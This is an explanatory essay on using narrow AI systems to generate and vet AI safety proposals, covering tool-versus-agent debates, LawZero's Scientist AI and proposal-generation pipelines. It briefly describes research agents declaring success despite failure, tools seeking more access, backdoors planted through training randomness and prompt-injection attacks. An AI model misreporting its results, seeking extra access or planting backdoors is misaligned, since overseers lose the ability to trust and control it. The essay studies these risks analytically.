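# Using Narrow AI to Find AI Safety Ideas, and When to Trust the Results

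## Narrow AI as a source of safety ideas

AI safety is the field concerned with making advanced AI systems behave as people intend and limiting the damage when they do not. The field depends on proposals such as a way to train a model not to deceive its users, a test that would expose a dangerous model before release, or a rule that a government might impose on developers. Until recently, people had to think of all these themselves. A narrow AI system, meaning one with a limited task, can now write thousands of them, and its users then have to determine which deserve time, money or trust.

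A **narrow AI** is a system built for, or confined to, one kind of task, with no goals or ability to act beyond it. The definition includes confined systems because most of the systems in question are language models (AI systems trained to predict and produce text) that could do many other things, though people dispute whether confinement makes them narrow. A **candidate** is a proposed safety method or policy that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. The **search space** is the set of all candidates that a given way of describing proposals can express. The **generator** is the part of the system that produces candidates, and the **evaluator** is the test, simulation, model or person that scores or judges them. A **proxy** is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about.

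The route planner on a phone has all these parts. Suppose a driver wants to get to the airport. The search space is every path through the road network that ends there. The generator assembles some of those paths, the evaluator scores each by expected minutes, based on distance and likely traffic, and the screen shows the best. Expected minutes are a proxy for a good journey, which for the driver of a tall lorry also means no low bridges. The planner is safe to run because it cannot steer the lorry, but it can still recommend a route under a low bridge if nobody included bridge heights in the score.

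### Kinds of proposal and kinds of task

Proposals for AI safety divide into technical methods for training or testing a model, such as having a second model read the first one's output for signs of sabotage, and policies for companies or states, such as compulsory outside testing before a release. In a 2025 essay on using AI labour for AI safety, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with both. It might come up with ideas for alignment (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend), criticise them and run the experiments. It might also help to design export controls, domestic regulation and commitments that rival parties can verify. An engineer can often test a training method on a small model within days, whereas a policy has to be judged over years, while much else in the country is changing.

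A second distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks, concerns how clearly success can be judged. Jan Leike wrote about it in 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on it. A **crisp task** has clear criteria for success that experts agree on. One example is lowering the rate at which a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) succeeds. Researchers at Anthropic point out that public benchmarks already exist for several failures of this sort, including deception. A **fuzzy task**, such as choosing the better of two research proposals, has no clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree.

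A **hard-to-supervise task** is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, although nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The safety example that matters most to Bowkis and colleagues is drawing conclusions about an advanced model from test results. Researchers cannot safely observe the model in situations where it could do serious harm, so they measure proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. If everyone's judgement is biased in the same direction, asking ten reviewers instead of one does not help, because averaging their answers reduces random error but not the shared bias.

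*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often researchers agree on which of two safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a language model. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements in which they reported strong confidence afterwards. These results suggest that one researcher's preference is a poor predictor of another's, but they do not show that the researchers were systematically wrong.

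### The argument for searching by machine

The case for using narrow AI to find safety ideas has four premises:

1. The space of possible proposals is very large.
2. People have explored little of it, and mostly along familiar lines.
3. Machines produce candidates cheaply.
4. Checking a candidate is often easier than finding it.

If all four hold, a researcher with limited hours should spend less time inventing ideas and more time checking them. Leike (2022) reaches the same conclusion in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written when he was at OpenAI. He adds that a system used to generate ideas need not be perfectly aligned, because its users will distrust its output anyway and discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate.

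The space of possible safety proposals is clearly large. A policy package of twenty provisions, each either in or out, has 2^20 possible versions, a little over a million. A reader who gave each one ten minutes would need about 87 working years. There are far more possible proposals in free prose. But searching this space is worthwhile only if the unexplored part contains enough good ideas to justify the search, and we can't determine that by counting possibilities.

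The claim that people explore little of the space is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It appears in a forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts from 2022, where one contributor illustrated it with invented figures. Of all texts of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^1000 are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would work. Researchers who are trying to find the truth reach only a tiny part of the promising proposals, but the contributor argued that most of those they reach would work, because the way such people arrive at ideas favours true ones. A machine that searches beyond familiar approaches may lose this advantage, so that looking promising is no longer a fair sign that a proposal works. On these figures, a random promising proposal has one chance in 2^100 of working,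 and selecting further for how promising it looks does not improve the odds.

Another participant objected that the same count would condemn human work, because nearly everything a person could write that looks like good alignment research would also be persuasive and bad, yet people still produce some good research. This objection seems right but incomplete. Counting the possibilities is of little use without knowing how the generator picks among them. A language model trained on human research inherits some of the habits that produced that research, but a system that searches for whatever reviewers rate highest is much less likely to keep them.

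In 2026, a language model can draft a proposal in minutes. The software researcher Martin Monperrus observes that an AI drafts fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to assess one. He expects reviewers in that position to tire, cut corners and eventually approve work they haven't read. The argument for using narrow AI to generate safety ideas therefore depends almost entirely on whether those ideas can be checked.

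### When checking is easier than finding

Many everyday problems are easier to check than to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. In computer science, the class NP consists roughly of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that checking is generally easier than solving, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

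Leike's best evidence comes from academic reviewing, which is generally considered hard. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend three hours each. In an experiment on the conference's reviewing, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of the acceptances of the most highly rated papers. The 77% somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because such conferences reject most submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. The reviewers still did better than chance, with about a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper. But they had finished papers with results to judge, whereas the researchers in *TASTE* were judging plans for work that nobody had done, and their first agreement was barely better than chance. Checking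 seems to get easier once an idea has been tested in an experiment, which is a reason to run small experiments early wherever the idea permits one.

Leike himself lists exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot measure what is in the bottle, so the market fills up with supplements that do not contain what the label promises. His most troublesome cases involve an adversary. A malicious system that controlled only the randomness in a training run could plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that its author can trigger later), and an evaluator who did not know the trick would find nothing wrong in the training code. If a reviewer suspects that a piece of code is dangerous to run, they cannot use the simplest check, which is running it, and rewriting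 the code from scratch may be less work than finding the flaw.

Reviewers can reject candidates they are unable to evaluate. For example, a reviewer who cannot tell whether a program stops can ask for one where the answer is obvious. A second machine can also help by pointing out flaws, since a flaw that is hard to find is often easy to confirm. In an experiment that Leike cites, people given a model's criticisms found 50% more flaws than they found unaided. How much this helps depends on the time available. One participant in the forum discussion thought that in a short evaluation it is clearly easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work, but that good work soon becomes easier in a long evaluation where informed critics point out holes.

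Even if checking an idea is easier than finding one, someone with 10,000 candidates most needs a reviewer who rarely accepts bad ones. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is sound, and that a reviewer accepts nine in ten of the sound candidates and one in ten of the rest. This reviewer keeps 90 sound proposals and 990 unsound ones. A stricter reviewer, who accepts half of the sound candidates and one in a thousand of the unsound ones, keeps 50 sound proposals and about 10 unsound ones. Losing the other 40 good ideas hardly matters, because the generator can produce more with some extra computing. It is much harder to make up for a bad proposal that has been accepted and put to use. The argument therefore depends on reviewers rarely accepting bad candidates, which cannot be assumed on tasks that are hard to supervise.

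### Where the idea comes from

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of future AI. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky used Google Maps to distinguish a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the user to decide what to do. He thought that even a very general AI could work as a tool, and that such a tool might help so much in thinking through the safety problem that earlier theoretical work on it would be unnecessary. He granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option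 first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user deliberately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but much less safe once someone tries to specify it. A planner that ranks explanations by how accurate they will make the user's beliefs is already computing its effects on the user. In an example he borrowed from another forum member, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine predicts certain death, and the patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction correct. His other objection bears more directly on reviewing proposals. The true answer to why a chess computer recommends a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so a person can see the recommendation displayed without being able to check it. This objection complements Karnofsky's concession, since a tool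 with no goal of misleading its user can still rank options badly, and the user may have no way to notice.

The simpler suggestion, to ask limited AIs for safety ideas, also circulated on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. One user proposed asking systems of roughly human level, kept in check by an instruction to minimise the time spent on a solution. Another preferred systems that outperform people at one specific thing and know nothing of the psychology they would need to persuade someone to release them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the sharpest later criticism of tool AIs, argues that they tend to become agents.

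Eric Drexler gave the idea a structure, which he calls the open agency model. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. The open agency model, set out in a later essay, instead divides the work into roles. Some AI systems generate many different plans on request, others criticise and compare them, people use these criticisms to choose a plan, and separate systems carry it out in small steps within a budget and a schedule. Most of the generated plans are discarded, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler says explicitly that very capable systems could fill any of these roles, so any narrowness comes from the arrangement rather than a lack of ability.

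By 2025 the proposal had become practical advice. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names three groups of tools worth speeding up. These are tools that help people foresee problems, tools that help rival parties coordinate, and tools aimed at a particular risk, including those for automated safety research. Forethought argues that speeding up a useful tool by even a few months could matter if it then arrives before the danger it addresses. It also expects AI to make some previously laborious strategies feasible, such as going through a large range of possible agreements and examining what different coalitions would think of each. It suggests that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus on such tools now, though this figure is a judgement with no experiment behind it.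 Its advice on which tasks to automate is more useful. It recommends tasks that recur, are within reach of current systems, and have clear inputs and outputs. Generating candidate ideas fits that description well, but judging them fits it only in part.

Carlsmith describes critics of the programme who think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. He attributes a strong form of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He thinks it would be foolish to give up such a powerful source of labour before seriously trying to use it.

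### The order of the work

The first step is to choose a system, which includes deciding what it may read and what it may produce besides text. The system then searches for ideas. It may write proposals in prose, combine policy provisions, or run experiments on training methods, and each of these needs its own way of describing candidates. There are soon more candidates than anyone can read, so they have to be ranked, nearly always by a proxy measure. People then review the shortlist by hand, checking among other things for anything the ranking didn't account for. Finally, someone has to decide how far to rely on each surviving proposal. Funding a small trial takes much less confidence than writing the proposal into law or building the next model on it.

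## Choosing a system that is narrow enough

A system used to search for safety ideas can be narrow in the subjects it covers or in the actions it can take. A language model may cover law, chemistry and poetry but only be able to output text. An automatic auction bidder may handle nothing but prices yet have permission to spend its owner's money. Both could be called narrow, so the word alone is little help in choosing a system.

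### Checking how narrow a system is

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency, roughly a system's capacity to make choices that change the world, into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to the system). Each is a matter of degree. The paper claims that an AI needs all three to slip dangerously out of human control, so removing any one should remove most of that risk. For someone choosing a system, it helps to split affordances into what the system has permission to do and what it could reach if it ignored that permission, which gives four properties to check.

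A system's range of knowledge is the set of subjects it can reason about. Developers can limit it by training a model on a small dataset for one task, or by distillation, which means training a small model to copy part of what a large general model does. A buyer can check the range by looking at the training data, or by asking questions from outside the task and seeing whether the answers make sense. The leading language models learned from a large share of what people have put online, so a buyer hardly needs to check that their range is broad.

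Freedom to act is what the system does without a person approving each step. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives examples ranging from a weighing scale, which can only show a number, through a robot that moves chess pieces, to a language model that sends emails and runs code over the internet.

Access means the tools and networks the system could reach if it did not follow its instructions. A model instructed to write only text has little freedom to act, but it has a great deal of access if it runs on a server with an open internet connection. Access is the easiest property to check, since an engineer can read the network settings without knowing what goes on inside the model.

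Whether a system has persistent goals is the hardest thing to judge. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning. A classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) does not qualify if it only fits its data, but it would if its designer gave one category double weight. By the same test, a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals of its own. Developers usually add some when they train it further to follow instructions and earn good ratings, and a user can add more by writing a goal into the prompt.

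They also argue that a system needs some persistent state to keep a goal, so one practical check is whether anything, such as a memory or a folder of notes, carries over from one request to the next. Operators can wipe the notes so that no plan continues in them, but this doesn't change preferences that training has fixed in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the weights are the same at every request.

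### Checking how well people understand it

Even a very narrow system can behave in ways that nobody can explain, so being well understood has to be checked separately from being narrow. The most basic check is whether anyone can write down the system's algorithm, the steps that turn input into output. For a hand-written program, the code lists those steps. Engineers know a neural network's training procedure and arithmetic, but they mostly don't know what its millions or billions of weights compute.

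Failures are predictable if users can tell beforehand which inputs the system will handle badly. Anyone who knows that a route planner's score leaves out bridge heights can foresee that it might send tall lorries under low bridges. Reasoning is inspectable if a person can follow how the system reached a particular answer. Language models will write out their reasons on request, but those may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

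The last check is whether the system has a tested record on the task in question, not just on a similar one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a small trial of research agents, meaning language models that propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next. The team built six agents to cover the stages from idea to finished paper and gave them four ideas in machine learning, including AI safety. Three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation, and one led to a published paper. Four ideas are too few to give a success rate, and the models date from 2025. The paper's list of recurring failures has held up better. The agents fell back on what was familiar from their training data, drifted from the plan when implementation became difficult, lost track of earlier context, and declared success despite obvious failure. The last of these failures is a reason to look at the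 raw results before reading the agent's summary.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest of the four systems compared here is a genetic algorithm that combines options from a fixed list. It starts with random combinations, scores them and keeps the best. It then makes new combinations by mixing parts of the best ones and changing a few items, and repeats the process for many rounds. The other three systems are a small model trained for one prediction task, a general language model that only writes text, and a research agent.

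| | Genetic algorithm over a fixed list | Small model for one prediction task | Language model that only writes text | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of knowledge | The list and the score | Data on one question | Most subjects people write about | The same, plus its own experimental results |
| Freedom to act | Returns combinations | Returns a prediction | Returns text | Writes and runs code, picks the next experiment |
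| Persistence of goals | One score, for one run | None, unless its training favours an answer | Preferences from training; no memory if each request starts afresh | Preferences from training, plus a task pursued over many steps with saved notes |
| Access to tools and networks | None needed | None needed | None needed | A computer at least, often a network |
| Known algorithm | Yes | Training procedure yes, learned rule in part | Training procedure yes, learned computation mostly no | As for the language model |
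| Predictable failures | Mostly: it exploits mistakes in the score | Partly: it is unreliable on cases unlike its data | Partly: it makes fluent errors and repeats familiar ideas | Least: small errors build up over many steps |
| Inspectable reasoning | Every score and every ancestor | Inputs and output, sometimes the influence of each input | Written reasons, perhaps not the real ones | Written reasons, code and logs, often too long to read |
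| Tested record on the task | Easy to obtain if the score is sound | Easy to obtain from past cases | Hard to obtain on fuzzy tasks | Easier to obtain on crisp tasks than on open research |
| Can search | Combinations of listed options | Variations on the kind of case it knows | Anything that fits into prose | Methods it can code, run and score |
| Cannot search | Options missing from the list | Cases described in new terms | Facts that only an experiment would reveal | Proposals that take years or whole countries to test |

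Suppose a government wants a package of rules for AI developers. A genetic algorithm might discover that compulsory testing works better alongside protection for whistleblowers, provided that its score reflects the difference. It will never include compulsory insurance if nobody put insurance on the list of options. A small prediction model might estimate what one package would cost developers, but another program would have to generate the packages. A language model can propose insurance even if nobody listed it, along with options that no one in the government has heard of, but it can't test whether any of them work.

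A research agent can make new discoveries, and Anthropic has used such agents on alignment problems. However, an agent learns only from experiments it can run, so it is well suited to finding training methods but not treaties.

The genetic algorithm is goal-directed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' definition, because it favors high scores over low ones. This is no cause for alarm, since its goal concerns entries on a list and it cannot represent anything outside that list, including the person who might switch it off. A persistent goal becomes worrying when the system also has broad knowledge of the world and can act in it.

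### The objection that a useful system will not be narrow

In the table, the systems that are easiest to understand are also the least able to propose anything new. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think there is a reason for this, which they explain in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Senior people in AI had suggested to them that a system with great rhetorical skill could persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development, and that it would be safe because it would only talk.

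Yudkowsky and Soares reply that talking is not a narrow task. To persuade a wary head of state, a system has to simulate how people might react to many different things it could say, then steer towards one unlikely reaction. Machinery that can do this will work on other problems too, much as a system that has learned to drive red cars will also drive blue ones. Developers train such systems rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot restrict the machinery to politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't consider AI that does alignment research narrow, and argue that it would already need to be aligned by the time it was capable enough to help.

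They also consider a far more restricted system, one that only outputs mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. They ask which theorem would stop somebody else's AI from doing serious harm. "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and people who understood intelligence well enough to turn it into one could probably design a safe system without the proof. They suspect that supporters of such plans picture a narrow system when they think about the danger and an almost unrestricted one when they think about the benefits. They compare Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer, which did not set off an economic boom, with ChatGPT, a much more general system that led people to expect one.

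Soares stated the dilemma in general form in 2022, replying to Drexler's idea of dividing AI into separate services. He argued that either the services fail to capture what matters about intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it. He addressed the reply to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals he discussed. The warning was apt, since Drexler's open agency model does not depend on keeping its components weak. That model therefore avoids the charge of irrelevance, but a capable component may still need aligning. Soares also expects unrestricted systems elsewhere to do their damage before people with restricted ones can prevent it. That may be a reason to hurry or to regulate the other systems, but it doesn't affect whether a restricted system's suggestions are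 good.

A system may also start out narrow and not stay that way. Gwern gives an economic reason to expect this. People who approve every step slow the work down, and if their approval takes up half the time, no improvement to the machine can make the process more than twice as fast. In chess played with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the human's role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

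Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A program that chooses which data to collect next can learn more from the same number of samples than one that doesn't, and Gwern cites possible gains of 50% or more for adaptive experiments over naive designs. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as the corresponding tool.

The economic argument is fairly weak for safety ideas. A trading firm loses money while a person stops to think, but a reviewer can take a week to check a proposed law. The argument about learning is much harder to answer, because where experiments are possible, a research agent that chooses each one based on the last one's results will probably do better than a model that can only write down its ideas.

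The short forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning tool is itself one of its owner's resources. The tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of those resources, so the best plan it can find may be to use the tool as an agent. A reviewer can at least watch for this, because it would appear as a proposal to give the system more freedom or more access.

### Limiting the combination

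In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get nearly everything they want from AI without building systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, a combination he considers dangerous. The least risky systems have only one of these properties. His examples are an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, and AlphaGo, which is highly capable and beat the best human Go players. Systems with two of the properties have wider uses but carry more risk. Aguirre would rule out systems with all three and require enormous care with anything close to that.

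He claims only that tools aren't inherently unsafe, not that they are safe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. If a system keeps some autonomy, he wants a guarantee of limits on what it can do, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

Nobody can yet supply such a figure for a large language model. The three properties have no agreed units either, so the scheme shows which direction is safer but not where to stop. The scheme does help to place the text-only model. A leading language model of 2026 is both general and very capable, so even without autonomy it belongs among the systems that Aguirre says will take major efforts to manage. When he judged that tools are probably manageable, he also assumed that they would stay close to the best systems of the time, and models have since moved well beyond those.

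Yudkowsky and Soares say of the proof-writing AI that a worldwide ban on everything else might work, but that the safety would then come from the ban rather than the AI. The same objection applies to any plan of this kind, and it is a fair one against anyone who expects narrow AI to make the world safe unaided. It matters much less to someone who wants a longer list of rules to consider, including rules that such a ban might contain.

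### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to found modern deep learning, instead wants AI that knows as much as possible but has no goals of its own. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he founded the Montreal organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million in donations, to develop a different kind of AI from the big companies' systems. The central part of LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

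LawZero relies on two features of the training to keep its Predictor from acquiring goals. One is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that most claims appear as statements that someone made. A web page that calls the Earth flat becomes a record that someone wrote that the Earth is flat, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. It should then be able to learn from text written by schemers without learning to scheme.

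The other feature is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody reads it. A footballer in Brazil's World Cup team could forecast accurately by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of data is never rewarded for making its predictions come true in this way. Before an answer goes out, a guardrail uses the Predictor again to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

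A separate generator produces new hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues do not hold it to the same standard, because a misleading argument can do little damage if a neutral estimator judges it afterwards. This arrangement is attractive for anyone searching for safety ideas, since they need to trust only the estimator.

LawZero's main result of 2026 is a theorem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define a dangerous Predictor as one that, even behind its guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. They prove that, under stated conditions on the training,

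P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group the Predictors that random starting weights could produce by how badly they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In a made-up example where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

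The paper proves the inequality but only argues that R and C are small. R should be small because a Predictor could cause this kind of harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions, and hardly any random network would do that. C should be small because nothing in the training favours harmful consequences, so any increase would have to be accidental. Both arguments are plausible, but LawZero is still building the system they describe. The paper specifies what the contextualization step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

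The theorem also does not cover misuse, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, or mistakes due to too little data or computing. The last matters most to someone who wants advice. A Predictor could satisfy the bound and still give a high probability to the claim that a worthless safety method works, because its data contained no case that would have exposed the flaw.

Critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is as firm as LawZero needs. One reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves". The paper concedes much of this. A user who keeps asking a Scientist AI what an agent would do next, and has a program carry out the answers, has built an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist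 AI* goes further and says that enough intelligence leads trivially to the other two pillars, affordances and goals. That seems too strong for affordances, since an intelligent system on a disconnected computer still has no network access. It is a reasonable worry about goals, because engineers can't rule them out by inspecting the hardware.

The Scientist AI has no tested record yet. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. The only experiment among the papers on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity. The design is worth following, but anyone who needs candidates this year will have to use something else.

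### A general model that only writes

For proposals in prose, a narrow enough system will usually be a general language model without tools. Withholding tools limits what the model may do, though its knowledge is still broad. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a general model keeps its other abilities when used for one purpose, but they are arguing against systems whose output would save the world more or less by itself. A reviewer who wants fifty proposals to criticise doesn't need a model with anything like superhuman persuasion, and can tolerate one that is wrong most of the time. This reply weakens as models improve, because a model that understands its readers very well may convince them for reasons unrelated to a proposal's merit.

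The restriction to text also lasts only as long as people keep to it. If a proposal contains code and the reviewer runs it, the model has in effect acted through the reviewer. If another program carries out the proposals automatically, nothing remains of the restriction but the name. Wider freedom to act has a price, as the evaluation group METR showed in August 2026 with its findings on AI agents that had attacked an outside platform, one of the incidents that prompted Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

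### A rule of choice

A sensible rule is to use the least general system that can express the candidates one wants, whether they are lists of provisions, sets of numbers, pages of prose or working experiments. If two systems can do this, the one with less freedom and less access is the better choice, even if both contain the same amount of knowledge.

Under this rule, the right choice is sometimes simpler than any of the four systems. With 20 provisions to combine, a computer that scores 1,000 packages a second can try every combination in under 18 minutes, so a genetic algorithm is unnecessary. With 60 provisions, the same computer would take more than 36 million years, and a genetic algorithm becomes worth using. A small prediction model suits a question with one measurable answer and plenty of past cases. A language model without tools suits proposals that need sentences. A research agent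 is justified only when candidates have to be run before anyone can judge them, preferably on a machine with no connection to anything else.

Following the rule can lead to choosing a system that is too narrow. A list of 60 provisions leaves out whatever its compilers did not think of, and the results won't show what is missing. One easy precaution is to try writing a few proposals that experts already respect in the system's format. If several won't fit, the format needs to be widened before the search begins.

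Another option is to use a general system for only one step. For example, a language model can suggest provisions, a person can choose 60 of them, and a genetic algorithm can search the combinations. The language model then has no part in the scoring and no opportunity to tailor its suggestions to the score.

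## Generating written proposals and keeping them varied

A language model that only writes text can draft many proposals, but repeated runs of the same prompt will produce some of the same ideas. The user has to make the proposals specific enough to judge and different from one another.

### From a question to a set of proposals

Generating a proposal starts with a research question and limits on the answer. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety proposals for researchers to score. They began with 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The model worked out what question might have led to each one, and the team discarded questions that were vague or gave away the answer. One question concerns prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of a model. The problem is to find research that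 would help a team whose defences score well on its tests but still let new kinds of attack through once the system is in use. The instructions also limited each proposal to one or two researchers, four months and $10,000 a month for computing.

The model then needs some literature, or it may propose already published work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model find and rank up to 120 papers on a topic, then put ten randomly chosen from the best into each prompt. Baig and colleagues also changed the papers between runs, and left them out of a quarter of the runs to vary the model's starting point.

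The next step is to sample the language model repeatedly. The model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different text every time. Baig and colleagues ran the model 20 times on each question and asked for four proposals per run, for a total of 80 proposals per question. Si and colleagues collected 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics.

Many of the generated proposals will be the same idea in different words. To find duplicates, a program converts each proposal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This cosine similarity is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing. Si and colleagues discarded any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The method catches rewordings well, but it can miss two proposals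 that use the same mechanism in different settings, so a person still has to read the rest.

A model can make new ideas from the surviving ones by combining the mechanism of one proposal with the test from another, or by deliberately changing a single idea. One system in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) borrows methods from other fields, reverses hypotheses and drops constraints. Revision comes last. Baig and colleagues had the model expand each chosen proposal to 400 or 500 words, thinking further about the difficult parts, and then compress it to about 250. They did this ten times per proposal and kept the best version. Such revision can make a proposal clearer, but it adds no variety because all ten versions share the same central idea.

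### What each proposal must contain

Each proposal in *TASTE* states a problem, one or two research questions, what the project would deliver, and an approach. In the prompt, Baig and colleagues tell the model to avoid habits they had noticed in machine-written proposals, such as inventing categories, hurrying past the hardest step and studying failures that nobody has observed. They also tell it to check whether a sceptic would do anything differently after seeing the results.

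Someone who has to judge a safety measure, and not just a research project, needs a few more things in writing. A specification for the prompt-injection question might read as follows:

> Propose four different ways to find out whether a defence against prompt injection will stop attacks its designers have never seen. Two researchers have four months and $10,000 a month for computing. They can use commercial models but cannot see inside them. Do not propose a bigger version of an existing benchmark. Fill in every field, in no more than 250 words per proposal, and write "unknown" where you would have to guess.

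The fields, with entries from one invented proposal, could be these:

| Field | What the model must write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What changes, and why that should help | Keep whole families of attack hidden from the designers and score the defence only on those, so that recognising familiar attacks earns nothing |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for it to work | The hidden families resemble what real attackers will invent |
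| Who acts | Everyone whose cooperation it needs | One team builds the defence, and another keeps the attacks and reports only a score |
| How it could fail | The likeliest way to get a good score without any benefit | After enough attempts, the designers work out the hidden attacks from their scores |
| What would refute it | A result that should make its supporters give it up | Scores on hidden attacks predict real break-ins no better than the old benchmark did |

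The last field probably saves a reviewer the most time. If the model can't fill it in with a result that would count against the proposal, there is little point in running the experiment. For policies, the field about who acts is just as useful, because it helps reviewers spot plans that depend on a regulator that doesn't exist or a promise no company would make.

A language model will fill in every field of a template whether or not it has anything to put there, so a completed field about failure is only weak evidence that the proposal deals with failure. In a comparison of physics proposals, described below, reviewers suspected that a machine had written a plan when it looked too clean, had a tight five-step structure or gave its timeline in round numbers.

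Baig and colleagues collected 1,071 ratings of their 135 proposals. On their scale, 1 means a typical idea from a language model, 3 means something a research fellow might suggest, and 5 means an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. About half of the ratings were 3 or higher, 14% were 4 or 5, and 2% were 5.

These figures are encouraging for machine-written safety proposals, but they cover only the best three of the 80 drafts for each question, so the raw output was presumably worse. A reader of Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The researchers scored no human-written proposals, so the ratings compare the machine with their idea of a fellow rather than with actual fellows.

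### Comparisons with human proposals

Most of the experiments that compare machine and human proposals concern machine-learning research, and one concerns physics. None covers safety strategy, such as what a government should require of developers or which risks deserve attention first. Their results apply best to technical safety proposals, which resemble other machine-learning research, and much less to policy.

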